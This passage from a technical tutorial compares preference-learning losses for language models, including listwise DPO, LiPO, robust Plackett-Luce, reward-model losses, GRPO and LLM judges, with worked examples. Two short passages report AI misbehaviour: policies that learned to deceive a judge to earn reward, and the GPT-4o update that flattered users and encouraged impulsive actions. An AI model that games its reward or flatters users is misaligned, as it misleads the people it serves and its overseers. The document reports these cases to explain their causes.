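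$$P(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

In the four-response example, A, B, C and D have rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The values of $e^r$ are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 12.12. A comes first with probability 7.39/12.12, or 0.610. Without A the total is 4.74, so B comes next with probability 2.72/4.74, or 0.574. C then beats D with probability 0.818. The whole ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D has probability 0.610 × 0.574 × 0.818 = 0.286.

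This is the most likely of the 24 possible orders, but an annotator whose rankings follow the model would give a different order 71% of the time. The order with B and C swapped has a probability of 0.187, and the reverse order has a probability of about 0.001.

### The listwise form of DPO

DPO's substitution works for lists as well as pairs. Writing each reward as the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$ multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction by the same factor, so the unknown term cancels at each step. Rafailov and colleagues derive the resulting loss for one ranking:

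$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}.$$

With two responses there is only one step, and the fraction equals $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2))$, so the loss is ordinary DPO. Rafailov and colleagues didn't test the loss on longer rankings. In their sentiment experiment they had four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, and they made six pairs from each set.

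The two options push the policy differently from the start. When every implicit reward is zero, the first step of the listwise loss pushes A up by 0.75 and the other three down by 0.25 each. The second step pushes B up by 0.67 and C and D down by 0.33 each, and the third pushes C up and D down by 0.5. These are the totals, leaving out the common factor $\beta$:

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
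| Listwise DPO | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| DPO, sum over six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

The pairwise loss treats the top and bottom of the list symmetrically. The listwise loss pushes D down the most, because D loses at every step, and hardly moves C. Neither loss changes if all four log-ratios fall by the same amount, so ranking more responses doesn't rule out the falling probabilities that Razin and colleagues found with DPO.

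### One list or many pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs and adding up their losses treats the pairs as separate judgements, even though they all come from one ranking. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, for example, the list implies A ≻ C. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but it is one of 362,880 possible orders and so holds only about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If the correct order is A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, an annotator who misreads D and puts it first gets three pairs wrong.

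Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model with a pairwise loss on all the pairs from their labelers' ranked lists. At first they shuffled the pairs from every prompt into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response in a list of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times. They then treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaged their losses. With this change, the model processed each response only once per pass, which took much less computation, and a prompt with 36 pairs counted no more than a prompt with 6.

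Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that a listwise loss should learn more efficiently because it uses the probability of the whole ranking instead of multiplying the probabilities of pairs as if they were independent. They tested this on lists of five responses to UltraFeedback prompts. After the same number of training steps, they used Spearman's correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) to measure how well the order of each model's probabilities matched the target ranking. Listwise DPO scored only slightly higher than pairwise DPO on all three models (0.113 against 0.100, 0.047 against 0.042, and 0.453 against 0.448). Five responses make ten pairs, so if each step held a fixed number of examples, pairwise DPO was also trained on fewer prompts.

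A reward model produced these rankings, and Haldar and colleagues kept only those in which neighbouring scores clearly differed. This filter removed the near-ties that people would often face when ranking five responses.

### Weighting pairs by rank and score

*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found no benefit from the Plackett-Luce loss over DPO on all pairs. The paper points out that the Plackett-Luce loss ignores the size of the gaps between labels. Three responses labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 have the same loss as three labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order of the second three is close to arbitrary.

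Their own loss, LiPO-λ, comes from research on search engines, where a system must rank documents for a query. It adds up the DPO losses of all pairs but gives the pair $i,j$ the weight

$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of response $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is its position in the list sorted by the policy's current implicit rewards. The first factor is large when the labels are far apart. The second is large when one response is near the top, since the discount falls from 1 in first place to 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third and 0.43 in fourth.

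Liu and colleagues set each response's label to its average chance of beating the responses in the list, counting its chance against itself as a half. For A, B, C and D that gives 0.75, 0.57, 0.47 and 0.21. If the policy ranks the responses correctly, A ≻ D gets a weight of 0.298 and B ≻ C gets 0.013, so the clear comparison counts 23 times as much as the doubtful one. If the policy instead ranks C first and B second, the weight of B ≻ C nearly triples to 0.036, because the misordered pair is now at the top of the ranking. A response's position depends on the other responses, so the loss is listwise even though its formula is a sum over pairs.

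In the main experiment, a 770-million-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model compared all of them. The prompts came from a Reddit summarization dataset and a dialogue dataset. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference answers, as judged by the same reward model and by PaLM 2, a Google language model:

| Loss | Summaries: reward model | Summaries: PaLM 2 | Dialogue: reward model | Dialogue: PaLM 2 |
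|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise logistic | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

PaLM 2's scores are uncertain by about 1 point, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is clear in dialogue but doubtful for summaries. Human raters showed a clearer preference for its summaries. Shown one summary from each of DPO, Plackett-Luce and LiPO-λ, they chose LiPO-λ's as best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%. In dialogue they chose LiPO-λ's response 27% of the time and each of the others 20%. LiPO-λ was the only loss whose results improved steadily as the lists grew longer.

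The raters judged the finished policies, but a reward model had ranked the training lists. LiPO-λ depends on the numerical label that the reward model gives each response, and a person who ranks responses provides only positions. Liu and colleagues ran one test with human rankings, using about 2,600 OpenAssistant prompts with three responses each. They had to derive the labels from the ranks, so every list had the same three values and the first factor in the weighting no longer reflected which gaps were large. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of the time against the reference answers, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. With 155 test prompts, the lead over DPO is about two and a half prompts, which is too small to show whether the weighting helps with human rankings.

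### Ranking metrics and rank-based weights

LiPO-λ weights each pair of responses by how much swapping them would change *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG), a standard measure of search results. DCG is the sum of each response's gain, $2^{\psi}-1$, multiplied by the discount for its position. Dividing DCG by its highest possible value gives the normalized version, NDCG. In the example, a policy that swaps B and C has an NDCG of 0.99, and one that swaps A and D has 0.76.

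Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, train on NDCG directly. NDCG changes only when two responses trade places, so its gradient with respect to the policy is usually zero. Their method, OPO, replaces the sorted list with a soft one, in which each position holds a mixture of responses. If the implicit rewards equal the example's true rewards and the softening parameter is 1, first place is 69% A, 25% B and 6% C. These shares change smoothly as the rewards change. Lowering the parameter makes the sorting more exact but the gradients noisier.

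Zhao and colleagues report that OPO beat the pairwise and listwise alternatives on models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also compared ways of making DPO pairs from a list of eight responses. Pairing the best response with each of the others worked better than pairing it only with the worst, and using every possible pair added little. A reward model again labelled the lists.

A ranked list can also train a pointwise loss. Haldar and colleagues weight each response by how often its rank puts it on the winning or losing side. With their preferred weights, one version of the loss for the example is

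$$-\tfrac12\big[0.50\,\sigma(\hat r_A)+0.25\,\sigma(\hat r_B)-0.11\,\sigma(\hat r_C)-0.64\,\sigma(\hat r_D)\big].$$

Each term of the loss contains a single response. The ranking only sets the weights, and the formula sets the zero level, as it does when KTO trains on split pairs. Haldar and colleagues classify KTO as a special case of this family. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this loss beat the untrained model 81.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for listwise DPO. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 55.3% and 48.6%. These gaps are much larger than the ones between listwise and pairwise DPO, so in these experiments the form of the loss mattered more than whether it kept the ranking whole or split it into pairs.

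### Best-of-K and top-k labels

Annotators can pick only the best response, or rank the best two and leave the rest unranked, instead of ordering the whole list. Plackett-Luce handles both by stopping after the last ranked response. Picking A as the best of four has a probability of 0.610, and ranking A first and B second has a probability of 0.610 × 0.574, or 0.350. Neither label includes an order for C and D.

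Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, call such labels *ranked choices* and derive losses for them from two models of choice, Plackett-Luce and a variant of the Mallows model. The Mallows variant depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. The chance of choosing a response falls by a fixed factor for each better response in the list. With a factor of 0.5, annotators would choose A 53% of the time, B 27%, C 13% and D 7%. In a comparison of two responses, the better one would win 67% of the time, whether the pair is A and D or B and C. The loss from this variant gives most weight to responses with similar implicit rewards and little to those that the policy ranks far out of order, much as KTO gives little weight to extreme examples. Tang and Feng suggest that this makes the loss less sensitive to noise.

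They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge it on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval also reports a win rate adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Loss and label | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
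| Plackett-Luce, best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, one pair | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top two of five | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

Training on richer labels beats DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval, but by less than one point after adjusting for length, so much of the lead probably came from longer answers. The gains on Arena-Hard are three to five points. With Plackett-Luce, adding the second-best response made no clear difference. The Mallows loss did as well on single pairs as Plackett-Luce did on choices from five.

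The second row conflicts with the LiPO results. In that row, DPO on all the implied pairs did clearly worse than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same top-two rankings, while Liu and colleagues found the two approaches about equal on lists of eight. The experiments used different models, lists and numbers of ranked places, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

Tang and Feng also varied how many places the label covered in a list of five. The AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% when the label covered only the best response, 53.0% for the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four, which amounts to a full ranking. With standard errors of about 1.7 points, the true win rates could all be the same. Tang and Feng suggest that lower places are harder to judge and add noise. That is plausible for human labelers, but here too a reward model ranked the lists.

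### Errors in the ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, change the Plackett-Luce loss to allow for wrong rankings. They assume that an adversary may replace a share $\rho$ of the label with any other ranking, and they train against the worst case:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{all rankings}}\mathcal{L}.$$

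The paper proves that the worst of the $K!$ rankings is always the reverse of the policy's current order, so a single sort finds it. If the policy's implicit rewards match the example's true rewards, the recorded ranking has a loss of 1.25 and its reverse has a loss of 6.77. At $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss is 1.53. The worst-case term grows as the implicit rewards spread apart, which discourages overconfidence. For two responses at the same $\rho$, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is $\log 19$, or about 2.9. Unlike DPO, the robust loss therefore has a finite target even with one label per pair.

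To test it, Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's lists of four and added errors to the training labels. One kind swapped the two neighbours with the closest scores, which would be B and C in the example. The other moved a lower-ranked response into first place. They measured Kendall's τ on clean test rankings, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

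| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong first place in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Wrong first place in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping the closest neighbours in every ranking harmed the Plackett-Luce model no more than putting the wrong response first in 40% of rankings, so annotators should be most careful with the top of the list. The correction made a sizeable difference only when every ranking had the wrong response first, which shouldn't happen in a real dataset. Even then, it did worse than plain Plackett-Luce at $\rho = 0.10$. Lists didn't consistently beat pairs either, since DPO scored 0.298 and Plackett-Luce 0.288 on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with clean labels.

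In a second experiment, the policy generated new responses during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the correction, lists of four did not consistently beat pairs. GPT-4 preferred Qwen3-8B's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 23.8% of the time after training on lists and 25.0% after training on pairs. With the correction at $\rho = 0.05$, these figures rose to 28.9% for lists and 27.7% for pairs, so most of the improvement came from the correction.

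### Lists with near-copies

Plackett-Luce also makes an assumption that better annotation can't fix. As Tang and Feng describe it, an annotator's opinion of each response is its true reward plus a random error, and the errors for different responses are independent. Under this model, the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what else is in the list.

The Plackett-Luce model fails when two responses are nearly the same. Suppose annotators rank a short answer S, a lightly reworded copy S′, and a long answer L. Half prefer short answers and rank both copies above L, while the other half rank both below it. Annotators are equally likely to put S or S′ first. L is never ranked second, but Plackett-Luce with three equal rewards would rank it second a third of the time.

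Since annotators are evenly split between short and long, S should beat L in 50% of comparisons. Fitting Plackett-Luce to the full rankings gives S a higher reward than L and predicts that S wins 56% of the time. Fitting it to best-of-three labels gives S a lower reward than L and predicts that S wins only 33% of the time, because L comes first half the time and each copy a quarter of the time. Splitting the full rankings into pairs gives the correct 50%.

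The problem may be common, because samples from one model often differ only in wording. Developers can remove near-copies before annotation. Tang and Feng also mention choice models with correlated errors, such as the nested logit model, but don't test them on language models.

### When a ranking is worth collecting

Rankings save the most reading when the prompt is long. An annotator who compares two 150-word summaries of a 2,000-word document reads 2,300 words. Ranking four summaries requires reading 2,600 words, 13% more, and produces six pairwise preferences instead of one. If the prompt is a 20-word question and the answers are also 150 words each, one comparison requires reading 320 words and a ranking of four requires 620. Comparing two answers to each of two different questions would require 640, and may teach the model more than ranking four answers to one question.

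Annotators should also be able to reproduce the order, because otherwise the lower places add mostly noise and fatigue. A small pilot in which two people rank the same lists can test this, but identical rankings are too strict a standard. Two annotators who fit Plackett-Luce perfectly would give the four example responses the same complete order only 15% of the time. They would choose the same best response 44% of the time and agree on 71% of the pairs. If the two people in the pilot agree about the top of the list but on only about 50% of the pairs lower down, the form can ask for just the best one or two responses, and the loss can stop after those places too.

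## Labels for training a separate reward model

DPO, KTO and the listwise losses train the policy directly on labels. The InstructGPT approach first uses the labels to train a separate reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that converts the internal vector at the end of a response into one number. Comparisons, scores and binary labels can all train a reward model, but the meaning of that number depends on the type of label.

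### Three losses and what their outputs mean

For a comparison, the usual loss is the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

It looks like DPO's loss, except that $r_\phi$ is the output of the reward model instead of $\beta$ times a log-ratio. For a response with a recorded score $s$, the usual choice is regression, which minimizes the squared error:

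$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\big(r_\phi(x,y)-s\big)^2.$$

For a binary label, with $t=1$ for desirable and $t=0$ for undesirable, it is the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}=-t\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big)-(1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(x,y))\big).$$

If many annotators judge each response and the network can fit their labels, regression trains it to output the average score, so an answer with scores of 3, 4 and 4 gets 3.67. The binary loss trains it to output the log-odds that an annotator calls the response desirable. If 88 in 100 annotators call response A desirable, the best output is $\log(0.88/0.12)$, about 2.0, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns that back into 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two outputs, so 50 and 49 for A and B fit as well as 2.0 and 1.0.

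| Loss | Label | Meaning of the output | Comparable across prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Comparison | Only differences within a prompt have a meaning | No |
| Regression | Score | The score an average annotator would give | Yes, if annotators share a scale |
| Binary classification | Desirable or undesirable | The log-odds that an annotator would approve | Yes, if annotators share a cut |

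With the binary loss, a reward model learns only the position of the cut between approved and rejected responses unless annotators sometimes disagree. In the four-response example, the perfect annotator always approves of both A and B, so the loss keeps falling as the model's outputs for both rise, and no label indicates which is better.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained both regression and Bradley-Terry models. The regression models mostly predicted numbers between 0 and 4, the range of the human ratings, where 4 meant perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful. The outputs of their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark.

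### What the next step needs

Best-of-n selection generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs only the order of the rewards within that prompt, so a Bradley-Terry model is enough. In the running example, it keeps A on both the first prompt and the harder one, whatever the offsets are.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that beat some baseline and lowers that of responses that fall short. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the baseline. A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without this network. As *IRPM* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. For a group of $G$ responses, the *advantage* of response $i$, which sets the direction and strength of its push, is

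$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j.$$

Adding a prompt offset $f(x)$ to every reward changes nothing in the numerator:

$$\big(r_i+f(x)\big)-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big(r_j+f(x)\big)=r_i+f(x)-\bar r-f(x)=r_i-\bar r.$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either, because it depends only on distances from the average. On the first prompt, with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the average is 0.625 and the sample standard deviation is 1.25, so the advantages are 1.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −1.3. On the harder prompt, the average is −2.375 and the advantages are the same.

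If both prompts instead shared a baseline, it would be the average of all eight rewards, −0.875. D on the first prompt and A on the harder one both have a reward of −1.0, so both would get the same slight push downward, although D is the worst answer to its prompt and A is the best. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the 3-point gap between the prompts might also be arbitrary.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Four responses with rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.005 and 0.99 get the same advantages as A, B, C and D, although their gaps are a hundred times smaller. If the reward model's errors are larger than those gaps, the advantages are mostly noise, but GRPO gives them just as much weight. A version called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

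Some tasks need an absolute score. A developer who wants good examples for SFT might keep every response with a predicted helpfulness of at least 3, and a product might withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't supply such a score, so Wang and colleagues consider regression models the better choice for filtering data. A binary classifier would also work if the annotators separated good responses from bad ones at the threshold the developer wants.

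### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Testing which loss trains the better reward model requires both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same responses, and Wang and colleagues knew of no public dataset that had both. Their annotators saw a prompt with two responses and first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and graded the preference as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the team recorded as a strength of 1, 2 or 3.

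The annotators saw both responses throughout, so their ratings probably fit their comparisons better than isolated ratings would. The difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. The experiment therefore compares two ways of recording a side-by-side judgement more than it compares rating responses one at a time with comparing them in pairs.

Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three answers were more than two points apart. It also dropped a further 22% whose average rounded to zero, which happens when, for example, two people slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training. Agreement, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa (0 for chance,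 1 for perfect), rose from 0.489 to 0.878, though discarding disagreements is bound to raise it.

The team tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Write $d$ for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $m$ for the strength of the preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}}=-\log\sigma(d),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(d).$$

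The regular loss ignores the strength. The margin loss, which comes from earlier work on the Llama 2 models, behaves as though the chosen response had a lead $m$ points smaller than it really has. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is the same as showing the model each pair $m$ times. The table gives the force with which each loss widens the gap, for a "slightly better" pair ($m=1$) and a "much better" pair ($m=3$):

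| Loss | Gap 0, slightly better | Gap 0, much better | Gap 3, slightly better | Gap 3, much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The scaled loss always gives a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one, whereas with the margin loss the ratio starts at only 1.3 and grows as the reward gap widens. The margin loss also treats the annotators' grades as amounts of reward, and there's no particular reason why "much better" should be worth 3 points on the reward model's scale.

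All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, on which a reward model succeeds if it gives the better one the higher reward. The overall score averages four categories. One of them, Chat-Hard, contrasts good responses with great ones:

| Reward model | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
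| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regular, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Scaled, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points. That gap is too small to tell which is better, because an accuracy of 93% on this many prompts has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information the annotators recorded. The model trained with the regular loss, which ignores preference strength, scores more than a point lower.

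Combining the two kinds of label worked best, but only with the scaled loss. Compared with the regression model they all started from, the scaled version scored 0.7 points higher, the margin version scored the same, and the regular version scored slightly lower. The team then moved the model's weights further in the direction that Bradley-Terry training had moved them. This added 0.4 points and brought the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the public leaderboard at the time. The team chose the best of almost 30 step sizes, so part of that 0.4-point gain may be luck.

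RewardBench tests only the order of two responses to the same prompt, which is the one ability that both losses train. Two models can tie on it without being interchangeable, because it doesn't test the absolute level of the regression model's scores, which a filter would rely on.

The annotators' written reasons were less useful. The team trained other models to read both responses at once and write which was better and why. These scored 88.1 with full explanations and 90.0 when trained to name only the winner, so reading the responses together didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that the task is harder because the model must in effect score each response and then compare the scores. They caution that a larger or more structured set of explanations might give a different result. A model that writes out its verdict can also need hundreds of tokens to do so, while a model with a numerical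 output needs about as much computation as one token.

The team also used its best reward model to train a policy, again starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One run used PPO. Another used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, with four responses per prompt and a *leave-one-out* baseline, which is the average reward of the other three. For A on the first prompt that baseline is 0.17 and the advantage is 1.83, and the offset cancels just as it does in GRPO. Two benchmarks, both with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, gave these results:

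| Training | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| DPO on the comparisons (three versions) | 52.6–52.9 | 40.4–41.1 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 |

Wang and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's lead to its baseline, because PPO's value network can be biased and unstable. Arbitrary reward offsets between prompts may be part of the reason. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, PPO's value network has to learn the offset for each prompt, and its errors directly affect the advantage estimates. The experiment didn't isolate this effect, and the two algorithms differ in other ways.

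### AI judges that score or compare during training

Newer work often replaces the numerical reward model with a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This judge can score each response alone or compare several, and the choice affects how much compute each training step takes. A group of eight responses takes 8 scores or 28 pairwise comparisons, or 56 if the judge is given each pair in both orders to offset its position bias. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that ten responses make 45 pairs, and uses a judge that ranks and scores the whole group in a single call.

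GRPO also needs comparisons converted into one number per response. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of the other responses that each response beats. In the example, A gets 1, B 0.67, C 0.33 and D 0 on both the first prompt and the harder one, so these rewards never contain a prompt offset. They also omit the size of the gaps between responses. GRPO would turn them into advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, which would push C down about four times as hard as its true reward would.

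Training with comparisons took Liu and colleagues about six times as long as training with scores on the same hardware, and they didn't attempt larger runs. They made scores less coarse by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If the judge gives a probability of 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4, so fewer responses tie. With both scores and comparisons, some policies learned to earn high rewards by deceiving the judge.

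*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons. It picks a random response from the group as an anchor and compares every other response with it, so eight responses need only seven comparisons. If the judge only names the winner of each comparison, every other response gets a binary label for whether it beat the anchor. For example, when B is the anchor, A wins and C and D lose, so the labels don't show which of C and D is better. When A is the anchor, the other three all lose.

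Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran knockout tournaments instead. In the simplest version, the judge compares responses two at a time, and each winner gets a point and advances until one is left. If four responses rank A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the first round pairs A with B and C with D, then A ends with 2 points, C with 1, and B and D with none. C finishes above B only because of the draw. Averaged over the three possible draws, A to D get 2, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 points, which is the right order. The method can therefore repeat the tournament with new draws and add up the points.

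The task was to write long research reports with the help of web search. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight reports per prompt, and a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family judged them against a list of criteria for each question. The untrained policy scored 32.1 on the benchmark, and training gave these results:

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours, first pass | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
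|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues argue that separate scores are hard to keep consistent and stop distinguishing between reports once the policy meets the easy criteria. The results partly support this. GRPO with a single overall score as the reward ended its second pass at 32.1, no better than the untrained policy. But the best of the five scoring methods, which normalizes different parts of the reward separately, reached 50.7, level with comparing all pairs.

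The differences between the tournament versions are hard to trust because the paper reports only one training run for each setting. During the second pass, the version with three tournaments lost 4.5 points and the version with four gained 8.7. The same judge model also graded the final reports, so the scores may reflect its preferences as much as the quality of the writing. The number of calls was also a poor guide to running time. One tournament needed fewer calls than separate scoring but took five times as long, perhaps because each call covers two long reports and later rounds must wait for earlier ones.

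In ordinary chat the case for comparing is more modest. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B judged its own responses to 1,000 real user prompts. When it saw two or three responses together, it gave each a score from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of a response's scores, so some information about gaps survived. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard 2:

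| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Each response alone | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with one random anchor | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On the hard prompts, where the margins of error are just under 1 point, only the two most expensive rewards improved on the untrained model. In creative writing, scoring each response on its own produced most of the gain at a much lower cost.

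For mathematics, the same researchers used separate scores, since an answer is right or wrong regardless of the other answers. Separate scores matter most when a problem is too hard for the policy. If all eight answers are wrong and each gets a reward of 0, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing. A judge that compared the answers would still rank them, and training would favour the best-presented wrong answer.

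To train the mathematics judge, the researchers collected 18,774 of the policy's own answers, labelled correct or incorrect by a stronger model, and rewarded the judge for matching the label. With this 32-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-1.7B's average on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2 to 43.4. The best of three numerical reward models raised it only to 36.1. The judge's size doesn't fully explain the gap, because even Qwen3-1.7B acting as its own judge reached 38.8. When the judge was trained instead on other models' answers, the policy's average was 40.4 or 41.1, below the 41.9 it reached with the same judge untrained.

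A judge can learn from comparisons but still score responses one at a time. *J1* (2025) trains a judge to score both responses in a recorded pair separately and rewards it when the preferred one gets the higher score. This is close to what the Bradley-Terry loss does for a numerical reward model, and it has the same limitation, since only the order of the two scores affects the judge's reward. *Think Before You Score* (2026) takes the same approach for image generation, citing cost and the risk of contradictory verdicts on the same pair as reasons.

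### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward for GPT-4o

The best-documented failure involving user feedback as a reward was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

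OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update it discusses added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

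A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose an honest answer gets 1.0 from the primary signal and 0.6 from predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If both signals have a weight of 1, the honest answer wins by 1.6 to 1.4. If the weight on predicted thumbs rises to 2, the flattering answer wins by 2.3 to 2.2.

A group-average baseline would not have prevented this. It cancels whatever affects all responses to a prompt equally, such as the bad mood of people who ask about refunds. Flattery varies between responses, so users' preference for it still affects the advantages.

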